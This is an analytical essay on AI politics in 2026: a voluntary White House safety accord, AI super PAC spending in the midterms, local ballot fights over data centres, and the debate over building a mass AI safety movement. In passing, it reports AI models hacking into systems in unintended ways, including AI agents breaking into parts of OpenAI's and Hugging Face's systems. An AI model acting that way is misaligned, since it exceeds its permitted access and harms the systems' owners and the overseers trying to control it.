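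The White House also changed its tone. Trump called fears of AI a hoax in mid-September, but on 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company training frontier models would set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board oversight committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord also says that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense, a small concession from Trump, who opposes regulation.

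Both public pressure and security incidents contributed to the accord. The White House meeting, held five weeks before an election, was meant to address Americans' fears, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Under one clause, companies should ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents of roughly that kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The incidents explain the clause well, but the election better explains why Trump wanted a public ceremony. The two causes are hard to separate completely because news of the incidents also frightened voters.

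Public pressure is harder to see in what the companies did on their own. The day before the meeting, OpenAI said it was holding back a model, Astra 6.1, because it had not met safety standards in internal tests. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already been asking for government guardrails. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest a less flattering reason for the talk of a slowdown, namely that both companies were spending money very fast. A company that wants to spend less has reason to welcome a slowdown if its rivals slow down too.

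### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wanted light national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter oversight. It had raised $80 million by the autumn, about half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

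| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Spent** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Congressional candidates backed** | 48 | 17 |
| **Won** | 41 | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which noted that two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. An independent tracker counted only $79 million of AI super PAC spending in House and Senate races, so the two networks' totals may include other spending.

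Leading the Future's 85% success rate mostly reflects its choice of safe seats. According to an analysis by The Intercept, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The group also evidently didn't expect AI to win votes. In February, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) that the group had planned from the start to run advertisements about subjects like immigration and economic opportunity, sometimes without mentioning AI at all.

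The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Becoming the industry's first target helped Bores at the beginning, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), but he lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

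That victory also cost Leading the Future another $25 million from Brockman, who withdrew his planned donation after many OpenAI employees objected. Staff pressure fairly clearly changed what a company's leader did, although the decision concerned a political donation rather than an AI model.

Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. So did Manny Rutinel, who had made his work on Colorado's AI legislation central to his campaign. The Colorado AI Act isn't about catastrophic risk, though. Jon Ossoff, re-elected as a senator for Georgia, spoke about extinction in his victory speech. Most candidates who made AI an issue campaigned mainly against data centres, including Sherrod Brown, who beat Husted in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas.

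Winning candidates didn't always agree with their backers. Ben McAdams of Utah was one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries but called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, whom it helped elect governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulation. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Did AI decide any races?

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November, with 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House in early counts. Voters also approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres.

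Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost, or 87%, had records in favour of accelerating AI. This doesn't show that voters punished them for supporting the industry, because Newsweek didn't say how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. If about 87% of them did too, Republicans who supported AI were no more likely to lose than those who didn't.

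The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) offers better evidence, from an August survey of 1,000 adults. People who opposed a data centre in their community were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the cause could run the other way, since Trump had loudly praised data centres and people who had turned against him might have turned against data centres too.

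The other reading is that opposition to AI benefited from a wider swing against the governing party. In an early count of the exit poll reported by CBS News (2026), Trump's approval was 38%, and more than twice as many voters said their finances had worsened as said they had improved. About 4 in 10 voters in the Associated Press's poll said they were voting to express opposition to Trump.

How important AI appears depends on the question asked, as it did in polls before the election. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours light regulation, emphasises the first two results below. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports the next two.

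| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Most important issue in vote for Congress (New York Times/Siena) | Under 1% chose AI and data centres |
| Ranking of 11 issues (Gallup) | AI and data centres came 10th |
| Were data centres crucial to your vote? (NBC exit poll) | 23% said yes |
| Were they crucial or a major factor? (NBC exit poll) | 56% said yes |
| Was government corruption a major factor? (CBS exit poll) | About 90% said yes |

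An issue can decide a close race without mattering much to most voters. Jeff Van Drew, a Republican in southern New Jersey, won by 17 points in 2024 but lost by three in 2026 to Zack Mullock, who attacked his support for an unpopular data centre in the district. If two in every hundred voters switched from Van Drew to Mullock over the data centre, that changed the margin by four points, enough to decide the race. But the margin moved by 20 points in all, so other issues probably accounted for most of the change. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) reports that Mullock wasn't sure how much the data centre had mattered, and that voters had most often asked him whether he would be a decent human being.

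Some Republicans lost even after changing position. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced a halt to new data centre permits before the election but lost to Hinojosa. His loss fits both readings, since voters may not have believed him or may have been angry about something else.

How politicians interpret the election may affect future policy more than which interpretation is right. A memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had warned that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians across the country "will not go near the next one", according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Democrats have drawn a broader conclusion. Congresswoman Lori Trahan argued in December that voters had backed AI guardrails (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026).

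Few people had voted for any particular guardrail. In the August survey, 13% of respondents gave distrust of AI and the industry as a reason for opposing local data centres, while more than twice as many mentioned the environment. Hot Air's *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026) quotes Rogé Karma of The Atlantic, who wrote that Democrats didn't even agree on which problems they needed to solve.

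Democrats will also need Republican help, because their 54 senators are six short of the 60 votes that most bills need. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 13 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Governors may face fewer obstacles to restricting data centre construction. In *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, Mansoor (2026) reports that the newly elected Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have all promised moratoriums on new data centres. The election may therefore limit where companies can build before it affects how they test their models.

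## Would a mass movement for AI safety help or backfire?

Voters angry about data centres might also fight for AI safety if somebody organised them. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks trying to organise them would do more harm than good. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he advised funders and established organisations to stay well away from the idea.

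Leicht accepted that many people already wanted AI regulated. He objected to funded groups turning them into a movement by recruiting supporters, teaching them the arguments for AI safety and calling on them whenever a bill came up. PauseAI's campaigns were growing at the time, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book was two weeks from publication.

### Demands that go out of date

As Leicht describes it, a movement commits its members to certain demands and judges itself by whether it gets them. Changing a demand can feel like betrayal, so it often leads to infighting. But which AI safety policies are useful keeps changing, because it depends on factors such as how good Chinese models are and how much computing power goes into training models rather than running them. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around limits on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, would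 have had an unworkable demand by 2025. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union succeeded with one fixed demand, but its supporters had such different reasons for it that nobody could lead them to another cause afterwards.

A movement also needs to know whether it is succeeding. Road safety campaigners can check by counting deaths, even as they move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure whether the risk of extinction from AI has fallen. Leicht adds that some apparent victories may be setbacks, for instance if a company stops releasing its most powerful models but keeps using them internally.

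Two years earlier, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had answered the point about changing demands. In Elmore's view, advocates should tell lawmakers what people want a law to achieve and leave the mechanisms to others. A demand to pause frontier development until companies can show that it is safe doesn't need rewriting for each new model, and it puts the burden of proof on the companies.

PauseAI has made that demand since 2023, and marchers in London were still making it in November 2026. Precise numbers go out of date sooner, but experts also end up relying on them. The European Union's AI Act, which did not come from a mass movement, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations to decide which models need extra scrutiny, though officials can change it.

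However, a lasting demand may not be useful. Whether a pause makes anyone safer depends on who must stop, what they must stop doing and who checks that they have, and Elmore leaves these details to others. Leicht's point about invisible progress is also hard to answer. A movement could count the laws it gets passed or the companies that accept outside audits, but these measure safety only if the laws and audits work.

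It is too early to say whether the movement can drop a demand that no longer makes sense, though it seems able to add new ones easily. In July 2026, the website of Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco protest group, listed a single demand, that the head of every major AI company promise to pause if all the others did. By September, its marchers were also asking the city's mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency.

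### Will other causes take over?

Fear of losing control of AI has never drawn large protests by itself, so Leicht expects organisers to recruit people through worries about jobs, the environment, inequality or big technology companies. These causes have more supporters and simpler demands. If the leaders can't explain what members should do about frontier AI this year, the members who joined for other reasons will decide for them. Lawmakers could then take credit for a law that satisfies the general wish for regulation but doesn't reduce the gravest risks.

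Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will deal with AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. He told Transformer that if safety advocates stay away from politics, their concerns will be left out. He thinks the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, because those are the issues people feel now.

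John Sherman, who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, worked in television and knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. He mainly worries about extinction but also wants to start from everyday concerns, and he thinks safety advocates should seek out people who are worried about their children or about data centres. Transformer illustrates the idea with a family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about new AI rules at work, a data centre is being built behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT.

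Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says that the climate movement could include very different groups because they agreed on one goal, to slow and reverse warming. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, she wonders whether groups concerned with AI could agree on such a goal, and suggests that they meet regularly to look for one. She also thinks many technical and policy people underestimate how well the public can understand complex topics. The discussions that Stanford organised for Meta partly support her, because participants did learn from them, though not much about how chatbots work. Members of a movement need to understand the danger and what the movement is demanding, which is probably easier than understanding how chatbots work.

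McCoy fears that safety advocates will have no influence if they stay out of a coalition, while Leicht fears that they will have too little inside it. Leicht's fear gets some support from a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would stop data centre construction until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share out its economic gains and keep it from raising electricity prices. But Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective", and calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems like deepfakes and electricity costs.

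The causes also mix at London's protests. In February 2026 PauseAI marched there with Pull the Plug, a new group founded by a film industry story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, the crowd's concerns ranged from human extinction to the harm AI tools might do to people's thinking. At another PauseAI march on 21 November, protesters told reporters about extinction and asked for a halt to training larger systems (Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*). Two weeks later, Pull the Plug led a march with banners about "dirty data centres". A bookkeeper there complained about lost jobs, farmland and water, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026).

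This looks more like two overlapping movements than a takeover. Safety groups didn't recruit most of the residents who fight data centres, so those residents weren't taking over a safety movement. PauseAI, which safety advocates did build, was still talking about extinction after more than three years. Leicht was right that other causes would dominate popular opposition to AI, as they did in the midterms, but that would probably have happened even if safety advocates had never organised a march.

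*Contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply on LessWrong to Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* (2026), makes a similar point. Leicht predicted that safety advocates will lose when a broad coalition negotiates the details of a pause, because every other group has more voters. He said they might have to give up export controls, for example. *Contra leicht on ai pauses* objects that this prediction requires safety advocates to be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to affect its terms. It argues that an anti-AI movement is coming anyway, so safety advocates should join it and try to steer it. A participant in the discussion added that the Sanders bill did contain export controls.

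Leicht agreed that the movement would happen either way. He worried about the reputation of the people who warn about extinction, who could have enough influence to damage their own position but not enough to change what a much larger movement wants. Small partners in coalitions are often in that position, so the combination is less odd than the reply suggests. But this is an argument about whether to join an existing movement, and in 2025 he was mostly arguing against starting one.

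### Support that looks bought

Leicht argues that when 5,000 people protest or phone, politicians care less about those people's votes than about the many more voters who may agree with them. If officials find out that a funded campaign organised the callers and passed them off as spontaneous public support, a practice known as astroturfing, they may also dismiss people who called on their own.

Suppose a senator gets 1,000 spontaneous calls about a bill and assumes that each caller represents 100 quiet voters, so she estimates that 100,000 voters share the callers' view. A funded group then recruits another 1,000 callers. If she comes to suspect that all 2,000 callers were recruited, and that each recruited caller represents only ten voters, her estimate falls to 20,000 even though the number of calls has doubled.

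Leicht thinks the moratorium on state AI laws failed in the Senate partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. PauseAI also campaigned against it, but the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon was so much more visible that nobody could plausibly credit the group with the result.

After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, a number of accounts on X made the accusation Leicht had predicted. They claimed that people who warn about AI were running a paid influence campaign, either for left-wing causes or to benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups spread the claim, and says it influenced several politicians and the White House. Johnston runs a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' misconduct, so he is not a neutral source, but he acknowledges that many well-funded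 groups are trying to spread warnings about AI.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs that favoured AI safety or opposed the industry on populist grounds had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, while pro-industry super PACs had spent $27.9 million.

It is less clear that movement-building caused the accusation. A resignation triggered it, and many of the targets were former employees and expert organisations rather than marchers. Leicht himself reported in 2025 that senior officials were already dismissing advice they could trace to the main safety funders, so avoiding protests would not have protected people whose salaries those funders pay.

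The accusation also did not stop lawmakers from listening. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi quotes a report that Soares had a meeting planned with one member of Congress that month, and about six came in with questions. So this prediction is half confirmed. Opponents made the charge and the White House apparently found it useful, but support for regulation has not obviously lost its value to politicians.

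### Can officials manage without the public?

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, makes a more tentative case for speaking mainly to policymakers. If the public divides into camps for and against AI safety, each attached to a party, working with the opposing party becomes harder, and the party in favour will ignore any danger that doesn't fit its wider views. Campaigners who address millions will also be tempted to simplify and exaggerate.

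The post also argues that public demand is often unnecessary. Officials quietly deal with asteroids and biological weapons although few people ask them to, and voters had little influence on Biden's executive order on AI. Persuading officials directly is also faster than changing public opinion, which matters if dangerous AI is close.

The asteroid example is weak because nobody makes money from asteroids, so an official who pays for a telescope faces no opposing lobby, unlike one who wants to delay the release of a frontier model. The weapons policy was not made entirely out of public view either. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, after a public row over chemical weapons and the deaths of thousands of sheep near a testing ground in Utah. The executive order did not outlast Biden's presidency.

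Elmore agrees that partisanship is a serious danger. Elmore wrote in 2023 that if Trump ever called for a pause, people who disliked him might turn against the idea overnight. But Elmore thinks that AI will become partisan whether or not safety advocates speak up, and that a movement with members from both sides is the best protection. The LessWrong post acknowledges that the subject has already become political without much effort by safety advocates, but says publicity could still make this worse.

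The gap between the parties widened in 2026. Trump calling the warnings a hoax is a more likely cause than marches of a few hundred people, but nobody can rule out that the publicity contributed.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports an experiment in which people in several countries saw competing political accounts of how AI and automation affect the economy. The accounts moved people's policy views in the expected direction, but made them less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions, so polarisation fell. If that holds for AI safety, publicity will divide people less than feared in the LessWrong post and mobilise fewer of them than Sherman hopes. It may not hold, because the accounts were about the economy and people could respond differently to a threat to their lives.

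Persuading voters and persuading officials are also less separate than the post suggests. Zvi reports that Representative Greg Casar became worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book written for the general public. Soares had struggled to get lawmakers' attention until the news of September 2026 led them to come to him.

### Do extremists hurt the moderates?

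Finally, Leicht argues that people will judge everyone in AI safety by the movement's worst members. Few outsiders know much about the field, so a shocking protest may be the first thing they learn about it. He says the field had already suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who gave money to AI safety and later went to prison for fraud.

The opposite can also happen. Extremists sometimes make moderates look reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call either outcome a radical flank effect.

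In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Within each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of a second group varied. Participants supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates then seemed less radical. Giving the second group a radical agenda did not have this effect.

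In 2024 Markus Ostarek and colleagues, including Rogers, published a study of real protests by the British group Just Stop Oil, which disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days in November 2022. The study compared survey responses from about 1,400 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have grown more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The increase of 2.6 points is small, and there was no proper control group because almost everyone in Britain could have heard about the protests.

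Neither study shows that radical tactics are good for a movement as a whole. In 2020 Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that actions such as blocking highways and vandalising property reduced support for the movement behind them. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular. The group said it had failed, but its protests made home insulation a much bigger issue, and moderate groups then won changes in policy.

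Elmore, who used to campaign for animals, says radical vegans made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get meetings. Leicht agrees that this can happen, but only when people can tell the radicals from the moderates. British people have known Friends of the Earth for decades, but most people have never heard of any AI safety organisation, and opponents can point to shared donors to argue that all of them are the same.

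In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht adds that a call for a pause has no moderate wing to benefit from it. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the idea within hours instead of offering a milder version. But Leicht also expects lawmakers to condemn the moratorium on data centres because that is an easy way to show that their own AI proposals aren't hostile to technology. In the experiments, a radical group similarly made a moderate one look less radical. This effect would help AI safety if those lawmakers' proposals included serious safety rules, but the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September.

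The clearest case of an organisation having to protect its reputation is that of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. It hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

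### How big are the protests?

The movement that Leicht warned about is still tiny.

| March | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | A few dozen |
| London, February 2026 | About 300 at its peak |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | Nearly 200, according to the organiser |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Between 200 and 400 |
| San Francisco, September 2026 | Dozens |
| London, November 2026 | Between several hundred and 1,000 |

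The lower July figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* and the higher one from Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). The London marches have grown, but the 1982 nuclear disarmament rally in New York may have been a thousand times larger than any of these. Elmore once said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

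The September march is the most revealing. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) dates it to 17 September, and Coxon had resigned earlier that month. Around that time, the pollster David Shor, whom Zvi quotes, found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year. Yet only dozens of people came to the march, though holding it on a Thursday probably reduced turnout. News of Coxon's resignation clearly did far more to alarm the public than any protest had.

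Some protesters have gone further and held hunger strikes. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's office for 30 days, and Michaël Trazzi held a shorter strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that the press covered them but neither company responded. The following January, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said "I think so" when asked about a collective pause. Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, cites this on its website, though Hassabis was answering a journalist rather than the protesters and has not paused anything.

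### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Reichstadter had co-founded Stop AI with Sam Kirchner, whom he met through PauseAI. They wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that a senior Stop AI activist had allegedly made. Both groups condemned violence.

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in the middle of the night. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters who was reportedly carrying a list of AI executives' names and home addresses. He had written online about extinction and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Two days later, police arrested two other people over shots fired at the same house, but no connection between them and the man has been reported.

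PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, as did most people in AI safety, including some of Altman's harshest critics. Many others cheered, and Transformer quotes one Instagram user who asked how to support the attacker's bail fund. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) connects this reaction to a wider anger at billionaires and elites, and describes another attack that had little to do with extinction. Someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

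Polls suggest the public didn't blame AI safety as a whole for the attack, since about as many Americans said AI was moving too fast at the end of May as in February. Leicht was more worried about how officials treat experts, which polls can't measure. But the lawmakers who wanted to meet Soares in September don't seem to have held the attack against him.

More violence could change this. In 2020, the political scientist Omar Wasow found that nonviolent protests by Black Americans in the 1960s made nearby white voters more likely to vote Democratic, while violent ones made them more likely to vote Republican. He estimated that the violence shifted 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters in 1968, probably enough to elect Nixon. That shift followed unrest in many cities, so it is weak evidence about the effect of one firebomb.

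It is also unclear whether a movement makes such attacks more or less likely. A movement spreads the belief that a company is about to kill everyone, and a person who believes this may conclude that violence is justified. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that decades of climate activism have not led to comparable attacks on oil executives. The suspect in the Altman case had been in contact with a group that forbids illegal acts, and this evidently didn't stop him. But he posted there only once or twice a month, and he could have read the same warnings about AI elsewhere.

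### Leicht's alternative

Leicht would prefer a variety of small organisations, each speaking for one group on one issue, to a broad movement. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Other organisations could represent workers, or artists concerned about copyright. Members of such groups are less likely to move to another cause, and the groups' mistakes are less likely to embarrass researchers who study frontier AI.

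However, an artists' group has no particular reason to ask for tests of dangerous capabilities. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, suggests building safety measures into laws on popular issues. For example, a law to protect children could make companies test chatbots for deception and sycophancy instead of checking users' ages. Such tests might have caught the flattering version of GPT-4o. It is harder to think of a popular issue whose laws would naturally include tests for whether a model helps with biological weapons.

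Small groups can look bought too. Some child safety organisations left a coalition in 2026 when they realised that OpenAI was funding it.

Leicht (2026) would rather settle the most technical questions quietly. He argues in *Seductive Salience* that once voters care a lot about an issue, the economy and the week's headlines influence policy more than its merits do. Popular anger is good for blocking a bill, because opponents only have to agree that they dislike it, but bad for producing precise rules. He even suggests that advocates and companies spend their political money encouraging politicians to talk about something else for a while.

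Leicht admits that the plan delays the public's say, but argues that elected representatives should have a chance to find a solution before voters judge the result. But voters can't easily judge a record on an issue that both sides have paid to keep out of the campaign. The plan also depends on companies being willing to compromise, and Leicht concedes that if they oppose all regulation, advocates have good reason to rouse the public.

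The attempt to keep AI safety a quiet issue may already have failed. In ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis* (August 2026), Leicht doubted that catastrophic risk would become a major political issue, because any event frightening enough to alarm the public would probably be a catastrophe itself. But in July, AI agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems without causing a catastrophe, and this, together with Coxon's resignation, was enough to get Congress's attention. Leicht was still partly right, since voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. He had also become slightly more open to slowing AI development. He still opposed an indefinite pause but thought a modest, coordinated slowdown could work.

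### After the midterms

The midterms encouraged advocates who want to join the populists. In the LessWrong post *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026) argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction will cut AI companies' profits, so the fight for AI safety is a fight against corporate power. The writer, who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises the political group Guardrails Alliance, wants safety advocates to learn from the left and the labour movement. Strong safety rules would certainly cost the companies money, but a measure can cost them money without improving safety. For example, a special tax on their profits would not make anyone test a model.

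Safety advocates also disagree about what to ask for. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, describe a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop making AI more capable or to make sure the most responsible developers stay ahead. A movement can hardly adopt both goals, and Rogers thinks it needs a single goal to stay united.

In January 2026 Leicht predicted that Congress would have a brief chance to pass an AI law after the midterms, before the presidential primaries begin to dominate politics in late 2027. He expected lawmakers to care more about passing a law than about its quality. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and its first AI bills will be a better test of capture than any march. Bills that cover electricity, jobs and children but omit frontier testing will count in Leicht's favour, while McCoy and Sherman will have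 the better case if the bills include testing because organised voters insisted on it.

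## How could public opposition to AI make it less safe?

Public opposition to AI could push development towards less careful companies or countries, or pressure companies into giving users a less safe product. It could also give companies a reason to hide their failures, or to keep their strongest models where nobody outside can examine them. A bill that leaves out frontier testing, by contrast, does little for AI safety but needn't do any harm.

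Even if opposition slows AI down, the delay alone doesn't make AI safer. Suppose protesters delay a data centre by a year, and its owner spends the year selling the model it already has. Any danger from the next model comes a year later, which has some value, but the model is no safer when it arrives unless somebody has used the year to test it, learn how to control it or pass a law. If the delayed company is more careful than its rivals, the delay could make AI less safe.

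### How much have residents stopped?

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The firm's total for all of 2025 was $156 billion (The Online Citizen, *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects*, 2026). The number of active opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 in that one quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The dollar totals count a project's full value even if it only starts a few months late, so they overstate how much construction residents have prevented.

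Legislators in 14 states also proposed statewide moratoriums on data centres, and Maine came within one House vote of passing the first.

Voters then decided ballot measures on data centres, though sources count the measures differently. Ballotpedia, an encyclopedia of American elections, has the most complete figures. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that by 13 November the side that wanted limits had won 46 of the 47 measures decided in 2026. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports 41 measures in ten states on 3 November alone, 40 of which went against data centres. The two counts agree if voters decided six other measures earlier in the year, all in favour of limits.

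FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports a different count, of 44 restrictions approved in November, from Redbud Consulting. The firm's list, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), draws on county election offices and local news as well as Ballotpedia. It includes advisory questions, and voter-approval rules written to stop a data centre, so a broader definition may explain the difference. In every count, only one town voted the other way.

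That town was Harwood, North Dakota, and its vote is a poor guide to whether people there like data centres. The measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large developments, and 325 of the 430 voters rejected it. Greenwood (2026) points out in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the measure would not have applied to the data centre Applied Digital was already building. A councillor still feared that the company might respond by taking its site out of the town, along with the tax revenue. The measure's main supporter said in The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* that he disliked the official wording so much that "even I would've voted no".

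Elsewhere the limits varied a lot. At least five Ohio towns approved outright bans, while four others banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some measures only impose a 180-day pause.

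A cap of 25 megawatts shuts out frontier AI almost as completely as a ban, though the National Law Review describes many of the measures as targeted, which is fair from a developer's point of view. An AI campus in Hutto, Texas, pictured in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), will have 600 megawatts, so replacing it would take 24 towns that each accepted the maximum.

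### What do residents object to?

The reasons people give are mostly local. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land use, strain on the grid, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune, said that the cost of new infrastructure falls on "the consumers of the utility", not the developer. Secrecy also angers people. In Harwood, construction began less than a month after residents learned of the project.

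Data centres bring some jobs to a town, but people fear that AI will take away more. Brookings argues that data centres have become a proxy for worries about what AI will do to people's livelihoods. Yglesias (2026), in *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real*, thinks that opponents are worried about local impacts and not about AI. The August survey mostly supports Yglesias, since few people gave distrust of AI as their reason, although people who can't vote on AI itself may well be glad to vote against a local data centre.

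Polls leave no doubt that the opposition is broad.

| Poll | What people said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, August | Oppose data centres in their community | 75% | The New Republic |
| Quinnipiac, September | Would oppose a new one in their community | 72% | The Straits Times |
| Pew Research Center | Would not be comfortable with a new one in their area | About 60% | FOX 2 Detroit |
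| Ohio Northern University, October | Oppose construction in their community (Ohio) | 55% | FOX 2 Detroit |
| Bowling Green State University, October | Favour a temporary ban on new construction (Ohio) | 71% | Trapnell |

In Ohio, more people wanted a temporary ban than opposed a data centre in their own community, which seems odd. Some may have wanted the ban only to allow time for better rules to be written.

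Companies can meet most of these objections without changing their AI models. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need, and to introduce new environmental plans. If these measures satisfied the neighbours, OpenAI would build the data centres and AI would be no safer.

### What does a local ban do to frontier AI?

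Public opposition probably does very little in the short run. State laws often protect projects that already have permits. Companies will probably train their next models in buildings that already exist or have approval, so the bans of 2026 will matter more for later models.

A developer that loses one data center site can look for another, perhaps in the next county. A move within the United States hardly matters for AI safety, because laws like California's SB 53 place duties on the company that develops a model, wherever its chips are. Moving would become harder if many states blocked new data centers at once, which is possible. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia, Maine and Texas have all called for a pause.

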